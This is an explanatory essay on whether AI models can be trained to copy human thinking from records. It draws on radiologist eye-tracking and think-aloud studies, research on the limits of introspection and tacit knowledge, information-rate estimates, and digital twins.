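# Cloning human thought sequences as training data for artificial minds: what is and is not feasible with current methods

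## What would be copied, and from what record

Cloning human thought means training an artificial intelligence on a record of what people do, say and report thinking, in the hope that it will think like people in general or like one particular person. The idea draws on robotics, where machines learn skills from human demonstrations, and on psychology, where researchers have long asked people to think aloud while solving problems. Most current attempts use language models, the programs behind chatbots, because so much of the record people leave is text. How faithful a copy can be depends on which part of a person it is meant to match and how much of that part is recorded.

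### A radiologist at her screen

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray looks over the lungs, the edge of the heart and the diaphragm. She zooms in on one corner, changes the contrast, moves on, comes back, and dictates a report. Instruments can capture nearly all of this. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded five chest radiologists at work. A camera logged the position of one eye and the size of its pupil 1,000 times a second, while software logged every zoom, shift and change of contrast. Each dictated word has a time stamp, so a researcher can look up where the radiologist was looking when she said it.

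A radiologist does much more when reading an image than she says in her report. She writes the report to tell another doctor what the image shows, so it gives findings ("small pleural effusion", a little fluid around the lung) and leaves out the shadow that she inspected twice and dismissed. It can also omit findings. After each dictation, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had the radiologists pick the abnormalities from a list, outline each one on the image and rate how sure they were of it, and told them to include anything they had forgotten to dictate. The radiologists could supply outlines and confidence ratings when asked, but an ordinary report contains neither in that form.

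She reveals more of her thinking if someone asks her to talk while she works, a method psychologists call a think-aloud protocol. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* (Yoon, Boutis and colleagues, 2020) used it with four physicians trained in radiology and seven medical students as they read X-rays of children's elbows. Some of what the physicians said consisted of explicit rules that can be stated fully in words. For example, a line along the middle of the radius, one of the two forearm bones, should cross a particular knob at the end of the upper arm bone. If it doesn't, the radius is probably dislocated.

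In other cases the physicians named the fracture in their first remark and did not describe how they recognized it. Experts often attribute this to pattern recognition, with "no reportable intermediate steps", as Yoon and colleagues write. In breast screening, radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can tell abnormal from normal at better than chance. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, found a faint version of this ability even for images in which no cancer was yet visible. In an earlier experiment that they describe, radiologists who sensed an abnormality this way could not point to where it was. Untrained viewers stay at chance even with unlimited time, according to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, so ordinary eyesight does not explain the skill. The radiologists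 use something they have learned but cannot put into words, which is usually called tacit knowledge.

### How a language model learns from a record

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to compute, from a stretch of text, the probability of each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it by feeding in the opening of an existing passage, comparing the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and adjusting the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. They repeat this over trillions of words.

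The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next word. Suppose the next word after "there is a small pleural" is "effusion". The penalty is about 0.51 if the model gave "effusion" a probability of 0.6, and about 0.11 if it gave 0.9. To generate text, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Models that process scans take the image as input along with the words and train in much the same way.

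The penalty does not depend on how the radiologist came to say "effusion". To predict her words well, a model may need something that serves the same function as her knowledge, and training does push it towards acquiring that. But any substitute that predicts equally well gets the same penalty, whether or not it resembles what went on in her head.

Roboticists call a recorded example of a person doing a task a demonstration, and the rule that turns what someone observes into an action a policy. They call training a model to predict the demonstrator's next action behavioural cloning. Training a model to predict the next word of a recorded report is also behavioural cloning, with words as the actions.

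Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as every report that one radiologist has dictated in her career. It uses the same procedure as the original training and shifts the model's weights towards her vocabulary and habits. Including her writing in the text that the model has to continue takes less computation and leaves the weights unchanged.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer without an example to match, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbots' medical answers for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor's graders score each answer against a rubric that they drew up with other specialists. Chiao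 says the model sometimes gives answers she would not have thought of. Such an answer earns a high score if it is good, so this training differs from copying her. The model learns to do her job, but it learns her way of doing it only as far as the rubric reflects it.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates it word by word, like the rest of its output, and because each new word depends on the text so far, the written steps can change the answer. A chain of thought looks much like a thought trace, which is a time-ordered record, in words, of what a person reports thinking. Whether the written steps actually produced the answer is a separate question, which researchers call trace faithfulness.

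### Four aims

Someone who speaks of copying a mind may have any of four aims in view, and a system can meet one while failing another.

*Competence* means doing the task well, by whatever method. A program that finds more tumours than the radiologist does is competent, but it is a poor copy of her because it reports tumours she would have missed.

*Human-likeness* means being hard to distinguish from humans in general, not from a particular person. A medical report generator has it if doctors cannot tell its reports from ones written by humans. Fluent phrasing and the customary hedges ("cannot exclude early pneumonia") may be enough for that, even if the report omits the patient's broken rib.

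*Person fidelity* means responding as one particular person would, including in situations new to both the person and the copy. If a radiologist tends to overlook faint nodules behind the heart, a faithful copy of her overlooks them too, even though a hospital would not want it to. She may also judge the same scan differently on a second reading. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave half-second impressions of the same images on two occasions, and only 13 were consistent enough to reach the usual minimum standard of reliability. A copy that disagrees with her on some scans may therefore match her earlier answers as well as she would herself. For this reason, researchers use test-retest agreement, the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers, as a benchmark for copies of individuals.

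*Process fidelity* means reaching responses by the same kind of internal steps as the original. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image, and a program learns to make its diagnoses by relying on that mark. On the hospital's archive, its diagnoses might match the radiologist's almost perfectly. But the radiologist was looking at the lungs, so she and the program would soon disagree on images from another hospital.

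Real systems mix these aims. In *Seeing through experts' eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) object that most programs for chest X-rays do not examine an image as an expert does. They train their model, GazeX, to reproduce where five radiologists looked and in what order. This is a step towards process fidelity, but only for the part of the process that eye movements reveal, since two radiologists can look at the same places in the same order and still weigh a shadow differently. It is not a step towards person fidelity, because Lee and colleagues define expert behaviour as the patterns that radiologists share, so GazeX is not meant to learn one reader's peculiar habits. Much of their case for the model rests on competence, meaning whether its reports and answers are right.

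The aim that matters depends on what the copy is for. Companies that want more capable agents (programs that independently carry out tasks on a computer) care about competence and treat people as a source of examples. Meta began recording its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements for this purpose in 2026, saying that AI models still lacked basic habits such as choosing from dropdown menus. It later suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal data leak, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026).

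A different hope is for AI whose reasoning people can read. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) propose training agents on people's spoken thoughts along with their actions. They argue that an overseer could then correct a mistaken thought, or stop a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out. This requires trace faithfulness, and it matters less whether any human would have had the same thoughts.

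Researchers also want models of people so they can study and teach human skills. *Modeling radiologists’ cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin* describes a model of the sequence of points where a radiologist's eyes settle, which is meant to help train new radiologists.

A digital twin is a language model that has data about one real person and answers as that person. Its value depends on person fidelity more than on anything else. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, fed a chatbot his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages, and that more than 1,000 employees can now consult it before they bring something to him. Even a faithful twin may not satisfy everyone. A lecturer at Harvard Business School offered students meetings with his AI double and found that they wanted to meet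 him instead.

### From thought to test

Whatever the aim, copying thought from records takes several steps, and each can lose information. A person has a thought and reports some of it, someone records the report, a developer trains a model on the record, and a tester compares the model with the original.

A report of someone's thinking leaves out the tacit part and much that the person could have said but did not. People who think aloud are told to put the task first and the talking second, so Yoon and colleagues expect gaps in what they say. When a participant fell silent for about ten seconds, the experimenter said "Keep talking", but the thinking had presumably continued during the silence. A report can also include reasons that occurred to the speaker only afterwards.

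The record usually omits the context in which a report was written. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset*, had a radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays without telling him why the patients had come in. He named pneumonia and heart failure much less often than the original hospital reports did, but his descriptions of visible features, such as a clouded patch of lung, were similar to theirs. The people who wrote those reports knew something about the patients and may have spoken to the doctors treating them. Part of the difference could also be the habits of this one radiologist. Still, a model trained only on the images and hospital reports has to predict "pneumonia" from a picture that may not have been enough on its own for the person who wrote the report to name the disease, so the model learns to guess. Recording can also disturb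 the work itself. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues asked for free-form dictation, so radiologists who normally fill in a template had to change their style.

A model trained on reports from thousands of radiologists blends them unless its input identifies whose report it should predict. Rare cases add little to the total penalty that training minimizes, so the model may handle them badly. It will also meet cases unlike anything in the record, a problem known as distribution shift. Later reinforcement learning can pull the model away from the record altogether, towards whatever the graders prefer.

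A later step cannot recover information that an earlier one lost. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, if each stage in a chain receives only the output of the stage before it, the last stage cannot hold more information about the first than any stage in between. A language model has also trained on the writing of millions of other people, so it can fill a gap in the radiologist's record with what radiologists usually think at that point. This will often be right, which makes the model more competent but also makes the gap hard to detect. Where she differs from her colleagues and has left no sign of it, the model has no evidence from which to reproduce the difference.

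Finally, each aim needs a different test. Checking verdicts against biopsies measures competence, and asking doctors to sort machine reports from human ones measures human-likeness. Testing person fidelity requires new scans, because the model may have memorised the radiologist's old reports. To test process fidelity, the tester has to go beyond comparing answers and either look inside the model or alter the scans to see whether the same alterations change both the model's verdict and the radiologist's.

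It also matters which person is copied. When the five radiologists in the study by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues labelled the same 59 X-rays, they agreed well on the presence of support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.10 on ground-glass opacity, a faint haze in the lung. A model that exactly matched one radiologist on that finding would often contradict the other four.

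## What people can report about their own thinking

People thinking aloud can report only what they have access to, and for much of the twentieth century experimental psychologists doubted that such reports were worth recording. They counted a subject's final answer as data but dismissed her account of how she reached it as introspection, useful at best for suggesting ideas. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University thought this was inconsistent, since the answer and the account are both things the subject says. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they proposed treating a report the way a physicist treats a reading from a balance, as evidence, provided one has a theory of how the instrument works.

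### Reporting from short-term memory

In one theory, people report from short-term memory, which holds the few things (perhaps four) they are attending to. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to bring an item back into short-term memory before she can talk about it.

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report each number she attends to, which might be the 45 and the 7, then a carried 3, the partial product 315 and finally 765. When she adds 3 and 4, the 7 comes straight from long-term memory, and there are no steps to report. The steps people can report generally last a second or two. Recognizing a familiar word or face takes far less time, and only the result reaches short-term memory.

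As people practice a task, they can report fewer and fewer of their steps. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run perhaps ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. A novice can therefore often describe steps that an expert cannot. This would account for the unexplained fracture diagnoses that Yoon and colleagues recorded.

Ericsson and Simon also distinguish three levels of verbalization by what the speaker has to do to produce the report. At Level 1, she says aloud what is already in words, such as numbers she is repeating to herself, and they predict that this will neither alter nor slow her thinking. At Level 2, she has to find words for something else, such as a mental picture of a bone. That takes time and can leave gaps, but it should not send her thoughts in a different direction. At Level 3, the experimenter asks why she did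 something, so she has to look for reasons that she may never have considered, and the search can change what she does next. Ericsson and Simon reviewed a further decade of evidence in *Protocol Analysis* (1993) and excluded requests for reasons from what they call thinking aloud.

### Whether talking changes the thinking

Several early experiments largely matched the theory's predictions. In one that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while learning which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 did the same task in silence. Both groups solved about as many problems, but the group that thought aloud took roughly 50 percent longer.

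Asking for reasons had a larger effect. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to state a reason for every move during practice later solved a harder version in fewer moves. A follow-up study found the same benefit when people stated their reasons silently, so the benefit came from looking for reasons, not from speaking.

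*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

An average effect near zero can still hide harm on particular tasks. Some experiments have found that describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Ericsson (2002) replies that valid procedures let people express their thoughts freely, whereas these experiments prescribe what people must describe. The distinction is fair, but whenever talking changes the result, it lets a defender of the theory say that the speaker must have been doing more than thinking aloud.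 The theory is testable only if researchers decide from the instructions, before they see the results, which kind of report they are collecting. Even if people score the same whether or not they think aloud, they may not have thought in the same way.

Asking experts to justify each step of a demonstration may improve their work, and therefore the model trained on it, but the record will show how they think when they have to justify themselves rather than how they usually think. In one study, clinical psychologists who had to talk through their judgements and answer questions about them took two to three times as long and seem to have weighed the evidence differently.

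### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, even though they answer questions about those processes fluently.

In one experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

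Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. In another study, they had students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Removing the passage had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 percent of the students who read the passage said it had increased the impact, and students who had not seen it predicted much the same effect. The readers therefore showed no sign of private knowledge about what had moved them. A model trained on explanations like these would learn a common theory of what moves people, which it could probably learn from other text anyway.

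Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also say that their studies do not rule out that people could sometimes report such processes accurately, for instance if someone interrupted them while they were choosing.

Ericsson and Simon's reply focuses on how the questions were asked. Participants could answer many of them without recalling the event, and the questions often came too late for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory. Some were about information that had never been in short-term memory, such as how someone would have reacted if the experiment had been different. A person in one experimental group also cannot remember why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never made that comparison.

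Both sides claim support from a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and most of them then solved the problem within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one instead, which Nisbett and Wilson take as evidence that people were guessing. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while the answer had come all at once to those who didn't report it.

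The two papers agree on much of what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and often know the intermediate results of their thinking. Reports made during a task also fit behaviour closely. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before placing each card and followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

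Ericsson and Simon's defence makes thought traces more credible, but it does not make them complete. A shopper thinking aloud might have truthfully reported that the last pair felt smoother, but her report would still have left out the effect of position. A model could not learn that effect from her words alone, but it could learn it from many people's choices if the order of the stockings was recorded.

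### Knowledge that resists words

People can leave out information they are using even when they report their thinking on the spot. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment from the 1970s in which people learned a category, wrote down their rule for it (about eight words on average) and sorted a series of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again from their written rules, and newcomers sorted them from the same rules. The learners' second attempt agreed more closely with the newcomers' sorting than with their own first attempt, so they had evidently known more at the time than they wrote down. All the attempts agreed fairly well, though, and a longer description might have closed some of the gap.

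Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that people could never describe everything they know. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observes that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. A witness can convey much of what she knows about a face by choosing from police pictures of noses, mouths and chins, but she still can't say how she matches the pictures to the face she remembers. In Polanyi's account, she relies on the features while attending to the face as a whole, and she may lose sight of the whole if she examines them one by one.

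Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes knowledge that people just haven't put into words from knowledge that is hard to put into words. In the 1970s he studied physicists who were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that nobody succeeded using published papers alone, and that they needed contact with someone who had already built one. Some of what they learned this way was easy to state once somebody knew it mattered, such as how short a particular wire had to be. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins attributes such gaps to secrecy, lack of time or a failure to realize what the other person doesn't know. Asking people better questions can often fill these gaps.

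Riding a bicycle is hard to teach in words. Physics can explain how a rider stays upright, but nobody can learn to ride by reading the explanation, because people cannot apply it quickly enough. Engineers can use it to build a machine that balances, although the machine need not balance the way a person does. Collins thinks the knowledge that is hardest to put into words belongs to a whole society, such as how to ride through the traffic of a particular city. Nobody has a full list of the conventions involved, which keep changing, and people learn them by living among others who follow them. Language models have absorbed many conventions from the writing of millions of people who follow them, but text is a better record of the conventions people discuss than of those they follow without comment.

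The builders of expert systems ran into these difficulties in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs gave advice by applying if-then rules, most of which came from a human specialist. A team at Stanford built one, called MYCIN, to advise on serious infections. One of its rules was that if the bacteria are round, stain in a certain way and grow in chains, there is evidence that they are streptococci. To write such rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, ran the program on a case, and asked what had gone wrong when its advice was bad. The specialist then mentioned conditions and exceptions that had not come to mind in the interview.

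Extracting the rules was so slow that Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called it a critical bottleneck for artificial intelligence. In *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986), Donald Waterman noted the paradox that specialists become less able to describe the knowledge they use as they become more competent. Ericsson and Simon's account of practice would predict this.

An alternative was to collect the specialist's decisions instead of asking for rules. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared the two methods for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set of rules came from a plant pathologist's account of how he made a diagnosis, and a program derived the other from plants that already had a diagnosis. The program's rules were more accurate on new cases, though the program still relied on a list of symptoms that people had drawn up. The result favours examples over explanations if the aim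 is competence, but it gives no reason to think that the program's rules were closer to the pathologist's thinking.

### How much thinking is in words

The value of a thought trace also depends on how much thinking happens in words. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has studied this by giving people a beeper that sounds at random moments during their day. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it, and he interviews them about it soon afterwards.

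*The phenomena of inner experience* (Heavey and Hurlburt, 2008) used the method with a group of students and found inner speech in about a quarter of the sampled moments. The students differed widely, and some reported hardly any inner speech. At other moments they saw mental images, noticed sensations or had feelings. They also reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought without words or images, such as wondering whether a friend will be late.

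Hurlburt's method avoids some of the problems that Ericsson and Simon identify, because people describe a particular moment soon after it happens instead of generalizing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt about their disagreement, still doubts that people describe their experience reliably even under these conditions. The interview might also encourage people to sort vague experiences into tidy categories. Sampling random moments in a student's day may also reveal little about concentrated work. In a Soviet study that Ericsson and Simon cite, electrical activity in people's speech muscles increased as they moved on to harder visual puzzles, which suggests that they talked to themselves more when a problem was difficult.

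*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared adults who reported very little inner speech with adults who reported a lot. The group with little inner speech did worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. The groups did about equally well at switching between tasks, where psychologists had expected inner speech to help. However, Nedergaard and Lupyan sorted people into groups by questionnaire, and Hurlburt has found that people's general beliefs about their inner speech often don't match what they report when the beeper sounds. Some people in the low group may have inner speech that they don't notice. But the differences on the verbal tasks suggest that the questionnaire measured a real difference between the groups.

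Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) make a stronger claim in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their ability to use and understand language because of brain damage. Some of them can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what other people believe. In brain scans of healthy adults, the areas that respond to language respond little to many such tasks.

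One objection is that these patients learned language long before their injury, and it may have helped them acquire the abilities they kept. People may also normally use language for tasks they *can* do without it. Nedergaard and Lupyan's results suggest that inner speech helps with at least some tasks.

If much thinking is non-verbal, many thought traces are translations into words. They can still be useful, just as chess notation preserves the moves of a game. But a model trained on them gets only the translated steps and has to learn its own way of getting from one to the next.

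### 640 people thinking aloud

Until recently, think-aloud studies were small because researchers had to code every transcript by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the coding and ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment to date. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player tries to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

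A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a search graph, a map of the positions the player considered. If a player starts with 2, 4, 7 and 9 and says "nine plus seven is sixteen", the graph gets a link from the starting numbers to a new position with 2, 4 and 16. "Four times two is eight" then leads to 8 and 16, which add up to 24. If she works backwards and asks how to make 3 and 8, the graph records a subgoal linked to the target of 24.

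Two of the researchers also coded 50 of the transcripts by hand, which took each of them more than eight hours on average. The best of the seven language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with them somewhat less than they agreed with each other. But it coded the whole collection in under two hours for $74, a job that Wurgaft and colleagues estimate would have taken a person 816 hours.

The graphs showed a good deal about which moves people tried and in what order. Players converged on the same sequences of two or three operations much more than a program choosing legal moves at random did. They solved problems that required division 20 percent of the time and the other problems 59 percent of the time. Of those who failed a division problem, 47 percent had never tried division, which an answer sheet would not show.

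Subgoals appeared in only 9 percent of trials. Players who set exactly one subgoal succeeded more often than those who set none (65 versus 53 percent), which could mean that working backwards helps. The result was weaker or disappeared when Wurgaft and colleagues used graphs made by two other, more error-prone language models, so it may partly reflect how the transcripts were turned into graphs.

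Thinking aloud seems to have changed the players' performance only a little. Those who talked solved 49 percent of the problems, while the silent group solved 53 percent of the same problems. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. The players who talked also took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems were hard for both groups, which is some evidence that talking did not change their basic approach.

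Much of the players' thinking was still missing. Players were told to say everything that went through their minds, and software prompted them whenever they went quiet. Even so, Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of the 6,400 trials, nearly a fifth, because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the task. In the remaining trials, a player who seemed never to try division may have considered it silently. The graphs also could not represent remarks such as "There has to be some multiplication here", which guide the search but are not steps in it. Better software could keep these remarks, though unspoken thoughts would still be lost.

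The traces also rarely show why one move came to mind before another. A player says "nine plus seven" because that pair occurred to her, but the process that brought it to mind was probably over before she could report it.

### What reports capture

People who talk while they work report these kinds of thinking well:

- steps that take a second or more and are easy to put into words, such as the partial results in mental arithmetic;
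- rules and hypotheses that they are deliberately applying;
- their current goals and plans, and their verdict on a move they have just made.

They report these poorly:

- images, shapes and movements, which they first have to translate into words;
- thinking that takes up all their attention, because they tend to fall silent;
- daydreams and passing thoughts, most of which they forget unless they report them almost at once;
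- background knowledge that they assume everyone has, although a good interviewer can often draw it out;
- the reasons for their choices, where a plausible theory can take the place of a memory.

They cannot report these at all, although they may offer an explanation if someone asks:

- how they recognize a face, a word or a fracture;
- how a familiar fact comes to mind;
- the individual steps of a skill that long practice has made automatic;
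- influences that they never noticed, such as the position of a pair of stockings in a row.

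## How much of a person a record contains

A person who could report all her thoughts would still be limited by how fast she can talk. People produce words and actions so slowly that a lifetime of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. Whether such a small record is enough to copy someone depends on how much the model has learned about people before it is given the record.

### Ten bits a second

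A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits a second. Meister described this rate to The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

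A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit and the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister don't count how hard or how long the typist presses each key, because neither changes the text.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so taking in one of them means absorbing about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits a second, before he began to solve the cube.

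At 10 bits a second, a person produces 36,000 bits an hour, 576,000 in a waking day of 16 hours, and about 10 billion, or 1.3 gigabytes, over 50 years. Most records are far smaller. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins from interviews that averaged 6,491 words. At five and a half characters a word and one bit a character, such an interview holds about 36,000 bits, the amount a person produces in an hour.

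The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Zheng and Meister allow 5 bits to store the strength of each one.

| What is counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| One interview of 6,491 words | 36,000 |
| 50 years of behaviour at 10 bits a second | 10 billion |
| The most a person could learn in 100 years at 10 bits a second, without sleeping | 30 billion |
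| The strengths of 100 trillion synapses | 500 trillion |

Fifty years of behaviour therefore provide one bit for every 10,000 synapses, and the interview provides one for every three billion. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained on someone's diary has the same limitation, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

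A copy of a person may not need to reproduce every synapse. Zheng and Meister argue that counting synapses vastly overestimates what a brain stores, because it treats every combination of synaptic strengths as a different working brain. They estimate that a person learns at most 30 billion bits in a lifetime and that her genome adds at most 6 billion. Fifty years of her output is not much smaller than that. But much of this output is repetition, such as "Good morning" or "no acute abnormality", and it leaves out much of what she has learned.

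### Is the figure too low?

The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits a second, in experiments where people respond to signals as fast as they can, to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognizing objects. Using 39 throughout would raise the 50-year total to about 5 gigabytes, still tiny compared with the number of synapses.

A more serious objection is that the figure covers only deliberate activity. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). In a published comment described in Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons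 in the central nervous system and carries most of the information that passes through a person. Copying a dancer would require this information, but copying a radiologist's judgement probably would not.

People may also think faster than they act. Zheng and Meister's measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, and Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, regards the size of any faster inner stream of plans and meanings as an open empirical question. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of having such a stream is an illusion. In their view, people could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second and mistake this for being able to have them all at once, though they have only one at a time. The speedcubing result supports them, but the competitor eventually had to show what he had taken in, and experiments that end in a response provide little evidence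 about thoughts that never affect one.

Counting experience instead of output gives a far larger number. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) assumes 15 distinguishable moments a second and 200,000 bits per moment, or about 9.5 quadrillion bits over 100 years. But each moment mostly repeats the last, so people take in much less new information than that. They probably also see less detail than they think. Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the point where they are looking, and the rest of the scene seems sharp because they can look at any part of it.

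Experience might change the brain without passing through this bottleneck. Zheng and Meister consider kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to edges covering about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. That difference amounts to only about 2 bits of information, log<sub>2</sub>(180/40). The calculation works for simple statistics that are the same everywhere in a scene, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands of patterns that a radiologist learns over a career without being able to describe them.

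### What the model already knows

A language model pretrained on a huge collection of text has already learned English, roughly what radiologists do all day and how people tend to feel after a bad mistake, so the record has to supply only what makes this person different. The argument that a record has too few bits to copy a person assumes that it has to supply the whole person, which would be true if the model started out blank.

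In principle, 33 bits are enough to single out anyone alive, since 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion, and the interview has a thousand times as many. But singling someone out of a list is useful only if the list already contains a full description of her, and no model has such a list. A model has instead learned which facts about people tend to occur together. Suppose a radiologist mentions that a patient once sued her over a missed tumour. The model can infer that she probably now recommends more follow-up scans than her colleagues do, because it was trained on many doctors' accounts of similar experiences. Her remark might amount to only 100 bits, but it should change the model's predictions about her in hundreds of cases.

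Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. Someone who hears "car" pictures a box on four wheels because she already knows what cars are. They also report that in a study of common nouns such as "penguin", 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a word, and each person assumed that others shared theirs. A model that reads "she's a difficult colleague" will give that sentence roughly the meaning most people would. A speaker who means something else is unlikely to say so, because she doesn't know that her meaning is unusual.

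General knowledge also cannot supply facts that nothing else about a person predicts. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine asking the diary-trained model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. The model would most likely make up an answer.

Rare situations are a similar problem. A radiologist may never have had to decide whether to report a friend who was drinking at work. The model can guess from what other doctors do and what she has said about loyalty, but she may not know what she would do until it happens. Recording more of her ordinary work would not help much, since her ten-thousandth report on a normal chest X-ray adds almost nothing new. An interviewer who asks about the hardest decision she ever made will learn more from far fewer words.

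A person's record probably contains too few bits to recover everything in her head, but it may still have enough to predict most of what she will say on an ordinary day.

### Keystrokes, screens and eyes

Other kinds of recording can capture things that a person never puts into words. A keystroke log, for example, can show that she typed "I strongly disagree", deleted it, waited 20 seconds and wrote "Thanks, I'll think about it", while the finished document contains only the last sentence. The log records which keys she pressed almost without error, and it needs no decoding. It also records the rhythm of her typing, which Zheng and Meister discard as noise because it does not affect the text. That rhythm may matter for person fidelity, since people type in recognizably different ways.

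A screen recording adds the situation she was responding to. At ordinary resolution and 30 frames a second, it contains about 1.5 billion bits a second before compression, but the computer produces nearly all of them. She contributes only the few bits a second that she enters through the mouse and keyboard. The rest is valuable because a model learning her policy needs what she saw as well as what she did. Even together, the two recordings do not show why she acted. If she pauses for 40 seconds before clicking "approve", she could be thinking carefully or taking a phone call.

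Eye tracking helps with some of these pauses. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so a tracker shows which details they could have taken in, but not whether they noticed them. People often look directly at something and miss it because their attention is elsewhere, and someone who looks at a sentence for three seconds may be puzzled, impressed or thinking about something else.

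### Reading the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by several seconds. It covers the whole brain, but each point in the image averages over a very large number of neurons. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues used fMRI to reconstruct continuous language from the brain activity of people listening to stories. A language model generated candidate wordings, another model predicted the brain activity each would produce, and the system kept the wordings whose predictions best matched the scan. A 2025 version aligns one person's brain activity with another's so that a decoder built for one person can work better on another.

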